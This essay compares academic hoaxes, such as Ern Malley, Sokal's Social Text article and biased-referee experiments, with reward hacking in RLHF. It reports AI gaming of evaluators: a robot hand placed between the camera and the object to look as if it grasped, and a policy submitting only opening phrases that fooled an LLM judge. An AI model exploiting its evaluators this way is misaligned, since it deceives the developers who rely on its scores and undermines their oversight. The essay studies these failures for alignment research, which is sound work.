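# Hoax Submissions as a Model for Reward Hacking

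## How an evaluator's tastes can be exploited

A hoax submission is worthless or false work sent to a publisher to see whether it will be accepted. The best known is probably the article that the physicist Alan Sokal placed in the journal *Social Text* in 1996. Reward hacking is a failure of AI training in which a model gains a higher score by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than by doing better work. The two resemble each other because both depend on an evaluator, the person or system that judges the work. Evaluators respond to some features that have little to do with quality, so a person or model that supplies those features can win approval without doing the work. The comparison is of practical interest to AI developers because they use approval from people or other models to shape how chatbots behave.

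### A poet and a robot hand

In autumn 1944 the Australian magazine *Angry Penguins* published sixteen poems attributed to Ern Malley, a fictional watch repairer and insurance salesman said to have died at 25. Max Harris, one of the editors, called Malley "a poet of tremendous power" in his introduction, which the website *Ern Malley* reproduces. Two poets of traditional leanings, James McAuley and Harold Stewart, had invented Malley and written his complete works in an afternoon and evening. According to the London Review of Books' *The Ern Malley Affair*, they opened books at random, strung the phrases they found into nonsensical sentences, and lifted three lines from an American report on draining mosquito breeding grounds.

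The hoaxers wrote their nonsense to three rules that they later made public, listed in *It is necessary to understand that a poet may not exist* (Parezanović, 2012). The poems should have no coherent theme, only hints of a meaning "held out as a bait to the reader". The pair should take no care over verse technique. And the poems should imitate the literary fashion of Dylan Thomas and Henry Treece, which Harris admired and wanted to bring to Australia. Harris did ask for biographical details before he published. They came from Ern's sister Ethel, whom the hoaxers had also invented. The hoaxers said her letters had taken more skill than the poems.

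OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained it by asking people which of two video clips looked closer to the goal. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The people watching could not judge depth from the flat picture. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to estimate.

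### How approval trains a model

The robot hand was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, and developers later applied it to language models. RLHF takes four steps to train a policy, which is the AI model seen as a rule for choosing outputs.

1. The policy produces a sample of outputs. In 2017 these were the movements of simulated robots and the play of Atari games. For a chatbot they are two or more answers to the same question.

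2. A person compares two of the outputs and picks the better one. The contractors in the 2017 experiments watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds over each choice. They gave no marks and no reasons.

3. The researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It assigns every output a number, $r$, and the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B:

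$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal numbers mean a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

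4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. With language models, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying far from the model they started with.

Then the cycle starts again with outputs from the changed policy.

Researchers use a reward model because people are too slow to judge everything a policy does in training. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and DeepMind (2017) put the share that a person had to review at around 0.1%. To teach a simulated robot a backflip, a person made about 900 choices in less than an hour, while the policy practiced for about 70 hours. Nearly all of the policy's reward therefore came from a reward model's prediction of what the person would have chosen.

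Errors can come from the reward model or from the people judging the outputs, and the two need different remedies. The reward model's predictions may be wrong for a kind of output that people have not yet compared. New comparisons help with that, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting them throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. With the robot hand, the people themselves were wrong. More comparisons from the same camera would only have added more judgments in favor of the misplaced hand, whereas the white lines helped by changing what people could see.

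Some developers don't rely on human choices. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes between trained reward models, fixed rules, such as a check that a final answer is correct, and AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. An AI judge replaces the slower human grader, but training then rewards the policy for exploiting the judge's blind spots.

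### Proxies, tastes and Goodhart's law

All these scores are proxies, measurable scores that stand in for the quality actually wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*$ for the wanted quality of an answer and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy, and calls the difference between them the proxy gap. Nobody can observe $r^*$ directly, so developers need a proxy, and nobody can measure the gap directly either.

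According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Biagioli and Lippman give an example in *Metrics and the New Ecologies of Academic Misconduct*. The *US News and World Report* ranking of American universities rewards small classes, so some universities cap classes at nineteen students to fit the ranking's definition of "small". This improves their ranking, but students probably don't learn much more in a class of nineteen than in a class of twenty.

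Here, an evaluator has a taste for a feature if that feature raises the evaluator's verdict without raising what the verdict is meant to measure. Harris had a taste for broken, allusive imagery. Wang and colleagues name length and flattery as features that raise the scores of chatbot answers in the same way. Bait, a term McAuley and Stewart used themselves, is content that a submitter includes because it satisfies a taste.

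Researchers disagree about how strictly to define reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) set two conditions. The proxy must correlate with true quality across the behavior of some ordinary starting policy, and training on the proxy must reduce true quality below that policy's level. The first condition excludes cases like a model trained on the exact opposite of what its designers want, which would do terribly but not by hacking a reasonable measure. The second excludes training that gives merely mediocre results. A looser definition, getting a higher score through flaws in the scoring, also covers a policy that pads its answers but is otherwise no worse than before. Researchers call it overoptimization when training continues until the score rises and true quality falls.

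Designers can't avoid this problem by choosing an unhackable proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a result by Skalse and colleagues, who found that a proxy is unhackable in the strict mathematical sense only if it equals the true reward up to a change of scale, in which case the designer would not need a proxy.

### The hoaxer and the policy

The parts of the two processes line up as follows.

| Publishing | RLHF |
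|---|---|
| Editor | Reward model |
| Submission | Output |
| Referee report | Reward signal |
| Hoaxer | Policy |

An editor decides what gets published, and a reward model does a comparable job when its score determines which outputs become more likely. The referee report and the reward signal both give the submitter feedback on the last attempt. The report can carry far more information, since it may explain over two pages what the referee found lacking, while the reward signal is one number. The table has no row for the human rater, whose nearest counterpart in publishing may be the years of reading that formed the editor's taste.

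It is less clear whether a trained system resembles the hoaxer. According to a press report of July 1944, *Ern Malley Poet or Hoax?*, McAuley and Stewart wanted to debunk a literary fashion that made its devotees "insensible of absurdity". The robot had no opinion of its evaluators. An algorithm made movements more likely if they had scored well, and misplacing the hand was one of them. Wang and colleagues argue that large models can reason about how people and programs evaluate them. If so, these models are more like hoaxers than the robot was, though it is hard to say how much more.

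An exploiter can also learn an evaluator's tastes by trial and error. The hoaxers sent Harris a couple of poems, got an enthusiastic answer and sent the rest. They needed so few attempts because they already knew the fashion well (McAuley had once been fascinated by modernism). OpenAI's policy, by contrast, began by acting at random, and it needed only a score after each of a very large number of tries, not a theory of what people like.

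Hoaxers also confess, usually because they set up the hoax in order to reveal it. McAuley and Stewart had hoped to fool better-known critics first, but Stewart had told a trainee journalist, and the story came out within weeks of publication. A policy does not disclose its reward hacking, so somebody has to look at the outputs and notice it. Even a confession may not settle whether the work is good. The English critic Herbert Read cabled his support for the poems after the exposure, and the American poet John Ashbery later gave students one Malley poem and one by Geoffrey Hill and asked which was the hoax. They split evenly. People can still argue that Harris was right about the poems, if not about the poet, whereas nobody can argue that the robot was holding the object.

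### A toy model

Suppose an author has 10 hours to spend on a submission. An hour on substance adds 1 point of quality, but the evaluator notices only 0.3 of it. An hour on bait adds 0.5 points to the score and nothing to quality. Spending all 10 hours on bait would therefore raise the score by 5 points, compared with 3 for substance, without improving the paper.

If the author spends all 10 hours on substance, quality is 10 and the score is 3. If all 10 go on bait, quality is 0 and the score is 5. Mixtures don't help. With $s$ hours on substance the score is

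$$0.3s + 0.5(10 - s) = 5 - 0.2s$$

so every hour moved from bait to substance costs the author 0.2 points. An author who cares only about the score will write pure bait. This stays true until the evaluator sees more than half of the substance, because only then does an hour of real work add more than the 0.5 that an hour of bait adds.

The evaluator could also try to care less about the bait. Suppose it cuts the weight of the taste from 0.5 to 0.2. Then 10 hours of bait score 2, 10 hours of substance still score 3, and the author goes back to honest work. But if the evaluator has a second taste that nobody has noticed, worth 0.4 an hour, 10 hours of that bait score 4 and quality drops to 0 again. The evaluator therefore has to keep the weight of every taste, not just the strongest, below the visible share of substance.

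Automated essay graders can reward the features they count even when an essay makes no sense. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes a program that writes incoherent essays full of these features. One essay received 5.4 out of 6 from a commercial writing tutor, according to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the e-rater grading software, then built a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, report that it flags BABEL's essays without adversely affecting a large set of essays written in good faith, but note that BABEL is just one type of gaming strategy. Perelman objected that the detector solved a problem that did not exist, because BABEL was a research tool that no student could have used. BABEL was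 meant to show that students could put the same features into any paper by hand.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) developed a general theory of such choices in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* Their agent also has a fixed budget of effort, and the evaluator sees only the features that the effort produces. In their main example, a student can study, which raises both the test and homework marks, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose each hour of study adds 2 points to both marks, while each hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to only one. If the teacher counts only one mark, the student gains more by cheating or copying to raise it than by studying. If the teacher counts both marks equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies.

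This fix does not always work. Suppose an hour of study adds only 1 point to each mark. Under equal weights, study then adds 2 points to the score and cheating adds 3. Other weights are no better, because shifting weight towards the test increases the gain from cheating on it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result for scoring rules that never lower the score when a mark improves. If the agent can replace the wanted effort with a smaller amount of unwanted effort and keep every feature at least as high, no such rule will produce the wanted effort.

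That limit applies to the toy evaluator if it can't tell bait from substance, because reducing the weight of a taste requires identifying the bait. If the evaluator forms a single general impression of competence from both, then 36 minutes of bait make the same impression as an hour of substance (0.3 divided by 0.5 is 0.6), and no rule for turning impressions into verdicts will make substance the better use of time.

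The toy author submits once and wants as many points as possible. Most real submissions have to clear a bar, and in the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), agents close to the bar prefer manipulation that takes little effort and may fail over improvement that takes a lot of effort and is certain to work. Authors with a career ahead of them also have more reason to be honest. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models agents who face a series of evaluations and keep part of what they have learned, so real improvement helps them again later, which reduces its effective effort. This reduction may not be enough. In the toy model, a point of score takes 3.3 hours through substance and 2 hours through bait, so by that paper's formula the later benefits would have to cut the effective time for substance by more than 40% before any scoring rule could make honest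 work the better choice. A hoaxer who submits once under an invented name gets no later benefits.

### Why such an evaluator can look accurate

An evaluator this bad may do very well on the submissions it normally gets, so people may not notice how bad it is.

Suppose three honest authors work under the original weights, 0.3 for substance and 0.5 for bait. They spend 2, 4 and 6 hours on substance, so their papers have qualities of 2, 4 and 6. Each has also picked up the expected style, which counts as bait, at half an hour for every hour of substance. Their scores are 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3. The evaluator has ranked the papers correctly and scored them in proportion to their quality, so someone who audited it on these papers would find nothing wrong.

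If the evaluator is completely blind to substance, the scores fall to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but the ranking is still perfect. A careful reader and a reader who looks only at style rank these papers the same way, because the honest authors who know the subject also write in the expected style. A fourth author who spends 10 hours on style and none on substance scores 5 from either evaluator.

Laidlaw and colleagues built their definition of reward hacking around this pattern. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The designers want short commutes and might use average speed as the proxy. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes got worse than under ordinary driving. The definition allows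 the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that ordinary driving never reaches, so many different proxies will pass the same test on ordinary behavior. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) therefore proposes training a policy against the whole set of such proxies.

Automated essay graders fit the pattern too. Business Insider's report of BABEL's score of 5.4 also mentions a 2012 University of Akron study that found little difference between machine and human grades across a large number of essays. The two results are compatible because students who write long, well-connected sentences with a wide vocabulary mostly have something to say, so a machine that counts these features will give most students grades similar to those from human graders.

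*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent case, in which researchers trained a policy to solve reasoning problems and used a language model to check each answer against a reference solution. On ordinary answers, this judge agreed closely with human graders. During training, the policy stopped solving problems and began to submit only opening phrases that normally introduce a solution, such as an announcement that it would proceed step by step. The judge kept marking these answers correct. The usual accuracy tests had given the researchers no reason to suspect that the judge would accept such a phrase alone, because in ordinary answers a solution nearly always follows it.

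## Sokal and Social Text, 1996

In spring 1994 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, came across *Higher Superstition*, a book in which Paul Gross and Norman Levitt accused left-wing academics of writing about science without understanding it. Sokal was on the left and suspected a right-wing diatribe, so he went to the library to check whether the book treated its targets fairly. He told Ruark (2017) for *Bait and Switch*, an oral history of the affair, that he thought it did in about 80% of cases.

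Sokal expected an ordinary critique to be ignored, so he wrote a parody and submitted it as a serious article to *Social Text*, a small left-wing journal of cultural studies. The field looks for political meanings in culture and, by the 1990s, was looking for them in science too. Sokal guessed that the editors would publish an article "liberally salted with nonsense" if it sounded good and flattered their ideological preconceptions, and he later posed this as a question in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*.

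### How Sokal built the article

The flattering conclusion was that quantum gravity, a still speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, has progressive political implications. Sokal gave no argument for any of the steps leading to it. He first quoted some philosophical remarks by the physicists Heisenberg and Bohr and asserted that quantum physics agreed with postmodernism, a loose family of theories that question claims to objective truth. Then he paired French thinkers with bits of mathematics and physics, such as the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan with topology, and linked them with vague references to "nonlinearity" and "flux". Finally, he claimed that science had abolished objective reality and was therefore free to follow a political strategy.

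Sokal had to invent little to imitate the style. Every work he cited is real and every quotation is accurate. He told *The New York Times*, in a story that NASSNL (1996) reprinted, that he had collected the silliest things prominent academics had written about mathematics and physics and made up an argument that praised and linked them. He cited two of the journal's editors, Andrew Ross and Stanley Aronowitz.

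The Ern Malley hoaxers made a trial submission. Sokal instead showed his article to friends without telling them what it was, to see how long they would take to work it out. Scientists soon decided that it was a parody or that he had lost his mind, so he tried it mostly on nonscientists, who were closer to his intended readers, and checked for obvious giveaways. The whole process took him two or three months.

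### Errors a student could catch

Sokal wanted any physics or mathematics undergraduate to be able to recognize the article as a spoof. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg (1996) found much of the physics accurate but "heavily adulterated with howlers".

One error in Sokal's paper is its description of the gravitational field in quantum gravity as a "noncommuting (and hence nonlinear) operator". Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. Rotations in space generally don't commute: tipping a book forwards and then turning it to the left leaves it in a different position than turning it first. An operation is linear if applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. Rotations are linear, because rotating the sum of two arrows gives the same arrow as rotating each one and then adding them. So an operation can be both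 noncommuting and linear, and quantum mechanics is full of such operations. The false "hence" let Sokal work in the word "nonlinear", and Weinberg also explains why he wanted it. For some postmodern writers, "linear" had come to mean old-fashioned and "nonlinear" to mean perceptive and avant-garde.

Sokal also wrote that physicists now saw Euclid's pi and Newton's gravitational constant G, once thought constant and universal, "in their ineluctable historicity". Pi is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter in flat geometry. It follows from a definition, so no discovery in physics can change it. A circle in curved space may have a different ratio, but that is a fact about the circle, and pi is still 3.14159 and so on. Sokal even printed Einstein's field equation in the same passage,

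$$G_{\mu\nu} = 8\pi T_{\mu\nu}$$

with pi in it as an ordinary constant.

A third error takes less training to spot. Sokal compared mathematicians who are content with standard set theory to liberal feminists who are content with legal equality and being "pro-choice". He wrote that standard set theory reflects its "nineteenth-century liberal origins" by including the axiom of equality, and that mathematicians supplement it with the axiom of choice. Neither axiom has anything to do with women's rights. The axiom of equality states only that two sets are identical if they have the same elements, so that {1, 2} and {2, 1} are one set. The axiom of choice states that, given any collection of sets that don't overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each, as the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel explained in a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater*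 (1996).

Weinberg thought the article would have been much the same if Sokal had got all the physics right, because its worst faults were the leaps from physics to politics. A physicist would have caught the physics errors within minutes. But a careful reader who knew no physics could have noticed that Sokal gave no reason for his claim that quantum field theory confirms Lacan's views on the mind.

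### Two accounts of the editing

Ross, one of the journal's two co-editors, gave his version of events in an email of May 1996, which Windward (1996), in *Re*, forwarded to another mailing list. The article arrived unsolicited, and the editors found it "a little hokey". They took it for a professional scientist's earnest attempt to find support for his field in postmodern philosophy. They asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophical speculation and most of the footnotes. He resisted, saying that scientists expected extensive documentation, and the editors concluded that he was a difficult author. They considered the article too much trouble to publish but did not reject it. Some months later they planned a special issue on the "Science Wars", their name for the quarrel that Gross and Levitt had joined, and decided that Sokal's article could appear alongside the others in that issue.

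Sokal remembered the editing differently. According to *sokal text* (Amato, 1996), he said he had repeatedly asked for "substantive comments, suggestions and criticisms" and never received any. The two men could both be right, because an editor can ask for fewer footnotes and less philosophy without commenting on whether the argument holds.

Ross's order of events is harder to accept. On 8 February 1995 he emailed Sokal that the editorial committee was reviewing the article, and Sokal replied the same day that he looked forward to the reviewers' comments. Sokal's *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (1997) cites a letter that Ross and Aronowitz sent to him and the other contributors to the "Science Wars" issue on 8 March. Four weeks is little time for a review, a failed negotiation and some months of limbo. According to Ruark, the journal accepted the article that spring,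 and Sokal sent a final version with only minor revisions on 15 May. The long wait came after that, because the issue did not appear for nearly another year. In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal said that some of the editors' chronology contradicted correspondence he had saved, but he did not pursue the matter.

The editors consulted no physicist, which nobody disputes. Ross told the *Times* that about half a dozen editors dealt with the manuscript. Robbins, his co-editor at the time, writes in *Belittled Magazine*, a look back after thirty years, that there were four readings, all positive, "and that, alas, was enough".

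The editors had not discovered the hoax when Sokal revealed it himself in the magazine *Lingua Franca* three weeks after publication. For the year before that, he had found excuses not to meet Ross, whose office was a block from his own. Even after the reveal, one editor suspected that Sokal had written the article sincerely and then lost his nerve.

### Which bait worked?

Bruce Robbins rejected half of Sokal's guess about why the editors accepted the article. In *Reality and Social Text* (1996), he wrote that they had disliked its jargon-filled references to postmodern authorities and had asked Sokal to remove them. They wanted the article because they thought Sokal was a progressive physicist willing to criticize scientific orthodoxy in public. In *On Being Hoaxed*, a draft for the magazine *Tikkun*, Robbins admitted that the editors should have shown the article to a physicist and should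 not have let it pass as one physicist's opinion, awkward in its philosophy and style "but politically convenient". Ross went further, writing that if a humanist or social scientist had submitted the same text, the editors would have found it sophomoric or outdated and rejected it.

If that is true, the author's profession and apparent allegiance attracted the editors to the article, while the footnotes lowered their opinion of it. Sokal had faked the allegiance, but he really was a physicist, and his question about what the editors would publish had not mentioned the author's profession.

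The editors had good reason to disown the article's prose, since newspapers were mocking them for publishing it. But Sokal remarked that their explanation, if true, might be more damning than the incident itself. At least one outsider, the sociologist Steve Fuller, also read the article the way the editors described. Fuller, who had written for the same issue, admitted in his letter to Lingua Franca that he had missed the hoax. He had taken Sokal for a physicist who fell back on postmodern jargon because he did not know the history of his own field.

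In the same set of letters, the literary scholar Franco Moretti wrote that the editors published Sokal not because he was interesting but because he said that they were. On this reading, Sokal's identity and his flattery can't be separated, because a physicist's praise was valuable for coming from outside the field. The same praise from a professor of English would have mattered much less, and a physicist who attacked the field would not have been an ally.

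One accepted paper cannot show why the journal accepted it. Sokal's had at least three features that could explain the decision: its author was a physicist, its thesis flattered the editors, and its prose was thick with jargon. Each feature could be present or absent, which gives eight possible submissions (2 × 2 × 2), and Sokal sent one. A journal that cared about only one of these features would have accepted it, whichever feature that was, and so would a journal that accepted nearly everything. To tell these explanations apart, Sokal would have had to send other versions, such as the same text under a literary scholar's name and a plainly written one under his own. Ross and Robbins were in effect predicting how those two would have done, but nobody sent them. Sokal also didn't send a version with sound physics and real arguments, which he would have needed to find out whether the nonsense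 made any difference. Other researchers have made such comparisons by sending out papers that differ in a single feature.

After the exposure, Sokal offered *Social Text* a sincere article explaining why he had done it. The editors refused it on the grounds that it did not meet their intellectual standards, according to Sokal in *Papers by Alan Sokal on the "Social Text Affair"*. Robbins recalls two three-hour meetings at which he alone argued for printing it. By then the editors knew that Sokal had tricked them, and some considered it an unforgivable breach of ethics. The rejection therefore doesn't test the thesis with the author held fixed, even though the same physicist was now submitting a conclusion they didn't welcome.

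Roger Kimball, a hostile critic of the academic left, offers a better comparison because he read the same text as the editors but had the opposite politics. He wrote about the "Science Wars" issue before he knew of the parody. As NASSNL notes, he too took Sokal's article as genuine, and he called it the most egregious piece in the issue. Neither Kimball nor the editors detected the hoax, so failing to detect it was not enough to get the article published. The editors also had to want it, though the comparison can't show which of its features they wanted.

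When Sokal announced the hoax, he said it showed, at the very least, that some fashionable sectors of the academic left had become intellectually lazy. A year later he claimed much less. He wrote that publication showed only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty, not that cultural studies was nonsense or even that its standards were generally lax. He thought a mainstream journal in the sociology of science would almost certainly have rejected the parody. He now said the editors had accepted it because it came from a convenient ally, flattered their preconceptions and attacked their enemies, but he did not try to say how much each reason had counted. He put more weight on the parody's quotations from well-known thinkers, which would have been just as silly if *Social Text* had rejected it.

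### Whether editors should have to suspect their authors

Stanley Fish, a professor of English and law, ran Duke University Press, which published the journal. He argued that Sokal had done the damage himself. In *Professor Sokal's Bad Joke*, Fish (1996) wrote that nobody in science or scholarship starts from scratch, so everyone has to take colleagues' reports on faith. He said Sokal had given his deception so many marks of authenticity that only a reader who began with "a deep and corrosive attitude of suspicion" could have detected it, and he feared that learned journals would now adopt that attitude. In an undated statement for the press, reproduced in Minding the Campus' *It Was Just Blather*, he also said that there is no defense against a skillful impostor "who is pretending to be himself".

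Boghossian and Nagel accepted part of this in their letter to Lingua Franca. The referee of an experimental paper generally has to trust that the authors ran the experiment and got the results they report. But Sokal offered an interpretation of some theories and reported no experiment, so an editor could judge his paper from the text alone. An editorial board should ask whether such a paper's arguments are good, not whether the author believes them. Weinberg made a similar point by imagining an economist who sends a conservative magazine arguments against the minimum wage that might be good even though the economist believes they are false.

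This reply works for the leaps from physics to politics, which any reader could see, but less well for the physics. An editor who doesn't know what a mathematical operator is can't tell from the page that "noncommuting" does not imply "nonlinear", just as they can't check a laboratory result. But the editor can ask a physicist, and Ross worked at a university with a physics department.

Fish's objection has more force if Ross described the editors' thinking accurately. He wrote that they had read the article as an act of good faith worth encouraging, not as scholarship whose worth they had to judge. They thought it might interest readers as a document of how a physicist approaches philosophy. Such a document is useful only if the physicist means what he writes, and the editors could not have found that out by reading more carefully. On that account, they were relying on Sokal's sincerity,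 and he faked it. Yet Ross also said that learning of the parody did not substantially change their interest in the piece, which is hard to believe if they had wanted to know what a physicist thought.

### The journal's reviewing afterwards

There is little sign that *Social Text* changed its procedure. Ross described the journal in 1996 as a non-refereed journal of political opinion and cultural analysis, whose editorial collective considered fiction and interviews as well as essays. Robbins writes that it "was never peer-reviewed" and that the question of peer review came up after the hoax, but he mentions no reform. He thinks an essay identifying science with power would probably fail to get "the required votes" today, which suggests that the collective still decides by voting. He had stopped attending its meetings well before 2002, so he may not know the current arrangements in detail.

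He gives a political reason why rejection would be more likely now. The left is less inclined to treat science as an opponent because the US government cuts research funding and sides with opponents of vaccines. If he is right, the editors' taste has changed but not their checks, so a physicist who flattered them with a more current thesis might still get it published without another physicist reading it.

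## Test papers that varied one feature

Sokal sent one version of his article to one journal, so nobody can say which of its features persuaded the editors. An experimenter can test a feature by writing two versions of a paper that differ only in that feature and randomly assigning each evaluator one version. With enough evaluators, both groups will have similar numbers of strict and lenient ones, so a large difference between the groups' verdicts has to come from the feature. Psychologists and doctors have run tests like this since the 1970s, mostly changing either the result a study reported or its author's name.

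### The same methods with a different result

In the 1970s, behaviorist psychologists recommended rewards for teaching children. Critics argued that a child who wins prizes for solving puzzles may lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop, which behaviorists almost unanimously denied. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) drew on this dispute to invent an experiment with preschool children. He wrote it up in five versions and sent it to 75 referees on the list of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a behaviorist journal.

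All five versions had the same introduction and methods. In the positive version, the children who had won prizes stayed interested afterwards, as a behaviorist would expect. In the negative version, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves, so the same graph became evidence against rewards. A third version stopped before the results. The other two had ambiguous results, discussed as evidence for rewards in one version and against them in the other.

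Mahoney got 67 reviews back. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 0 to 6, and a recommendation of 2 means acceptance with major revisions. The last column gives the share of referees who pointed out a mistake in the text.

| Version | Methods | Recommendation | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Negative results | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
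| Mixed results, discussion for rewards | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, discussion against rewards | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Referees who got the result they favored also thought better of the methods, which were identical. One reader of the positive version found "little to criticize", while a reader of the negative version saw so many problems that it was hard to know where to begin. But a discussion section that merely agreed with the referees made no detectable difference.

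Mahoney made the mistake by accident. He meant to describe twelve children, the number listed in the results table, but in the methods section he wrote that eight children were divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees with the positive version mentioned this, compared with 10 of the 14 with the negative version. This is better evidence than the ratings because the mistake is a matter of arithmetic, while referees can disagree about how good a method is.

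When referees search harder for errors in papers whose results they doubt, errors survive mainly in papers whose results the field already likes. The extra scrutiny may still be sensible for an individual referee. A behaviorist who has read many studies in which rewards did no harm could argue that a study finding harm is more likely to contain an error. But that doesn't explain why referees gave the same methods a lower mark.

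The groups were very small, however, and a single referee in the group of twelve moves the percentage by eight points. The referees in the last row of the table gave poor marks but mostly missed the mistake, which does not fit the simple explanation that people find more mistakes in papers they dislike. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments on peer review, Boudreau (2026) adds that some referees may have welcomed the negative result, and that Mahoney did not show that the groups were alike to begin with. Referees of the same version barely agreed with one another. They expected their agreement on the quality of the methods to be about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it was 0.03. Boudreau treats the study as an important forerunner rather than a precise measurement, which seems right.

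William Epstein, a consultant in social policy, sent a made-up study to 146 journals in social work and related fields, according to Serebnick's *Identifying Unethical Practices in Journal Publishing* (1991). In half of the copies a social worker's intervention helped an asthmatic child, and in the other half it didn't. The advocacy group NCCPR (2009) describes the intervention as taking children from their parents, and says that 53% of the journals with the positive version accepted it, compared with 14% of those with the negative version. Both percentages are second-hand, and Epstein called his quantitative results tentative. He was much surer that few referees at social work journals had written anything knowledgeable or objective, and that the best reports came from other disciplines.

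Both men got into trouble. Serebnick reports that three editors tried to have Mahoney fired or denied tenure. The National Association of Social Workers charged Epstein with deceiving the editors and failing to get their consent. A board found against him in December 1988, but the association's executive committee later overruled it, calling the matter a disagreement about research methods. Epstein's defenders pointed out that editors who had agreed to a test of their bias would have behaved differently.

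Later experimenters compromised by warning reviewers that a test paper might arrive in the coming year and letting them opt out. Emerson and colleagues did this in the largest experiment that varied a paper's results, which they ran at two orthopedic journals in 2008 and 2009. Science News' *Journal bias* describes their invented trial, in which all patients received an antibiotic before surgery and half also received it for another 24 hours. In one version of the paper, one treatment worked better, and in the other there was no clear difference. Surgeons were still debating which treatment to use, so either result would have been useful. This weakens the behaviorist's defense, because reviewers had no strong reason to think either result was a mistake.

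Of 238 reviewers, 210 sent a report. They recommended the positive version for publication 97.3% of the time and the no-difference version 80.0% of the time. They also gave the identical methods section a higher score in the positive version, 8.24 out of 10 against 7.53. The researchers had planted five errors in both versions, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 of them in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a short summary for science editors, treats the differences in recommendations, errors found and methods scores as three forms of the same bias.

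The toy evaluator in the first section detected 0.3 of a paper's substance, whatever else the paper contained. Real referees seem to notice less when they like the result. Bait can therefore raise the verdict directly and also make referees less likely to find the faults. A hoaxer who invents data can add bait without extra work by choosing the result that the referee would like to see, while an honest researcher has to report what the experiment produced.

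The experiment was stronger than Mahoney's, but its effect was uneven. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* the gap was 98% to 71%. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* it was only 97% to 90%, which could have been due to chance. The reviewers were also poor at finding errors in either version. They mentioned about 17% of the planted errors in the no-difference paper and about half that, 8%, in the positive one. Some reviewers may have noticed errors without mentioning them, and Boudreau warns that every count of this kind is a lower bound.

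The language of a paper can also influence its reviewers. Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, told Science News about a test from around 1990 in which Scandinavian reviewers read a paper either in English or in their own language. They overwhelmingly rated the English version as stronger, and they more often missed the errors he had planted in it. Translating a paper doesn't improve its statistics, but reviewers had presumably come to associate English with serious research.

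A more recent field experiment, *Metascience on Peer Review*, varied both whether a study was original and whether its main result was statistically significant. It involved 127 reviewers at a psychology conference, according to Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* Studies with significant results scored about one point higher out of ten, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The researchers called this a small bias. So reviewers in several fields probably prefer positive results, but Mahoney's large differences are a bad guide to the usual size of that preference.

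### The same text under a different name

Peters and Ceci (1982) took twelve articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments and sent them back to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. They changed the authors' names and replaced their affiliations with invented, humble institutions, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized an article. That left nine articles for review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

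This sounds like strong proof that the original names had carried the papers. But these journals rejected about 80% of everything they received. If each of the nine papers had an independent 80% chance of rejection, the probability of at least eight rejections would be

$$9 \times 0.8^8 \times 0.2 + 0.8^9 \approx 0.44$$

so a result this bad would happen nearly half the time without any bias against unknown authors. Of course, these papers had passed once before and should have been better than the average submission. If their real chance of rejection was 50%, the probability falls to 2%. The result therefore depends on how well a first acceptance predicts a second, and Peters and Ceci had no way to measure that, because they did not resubmit any papers under the original names.

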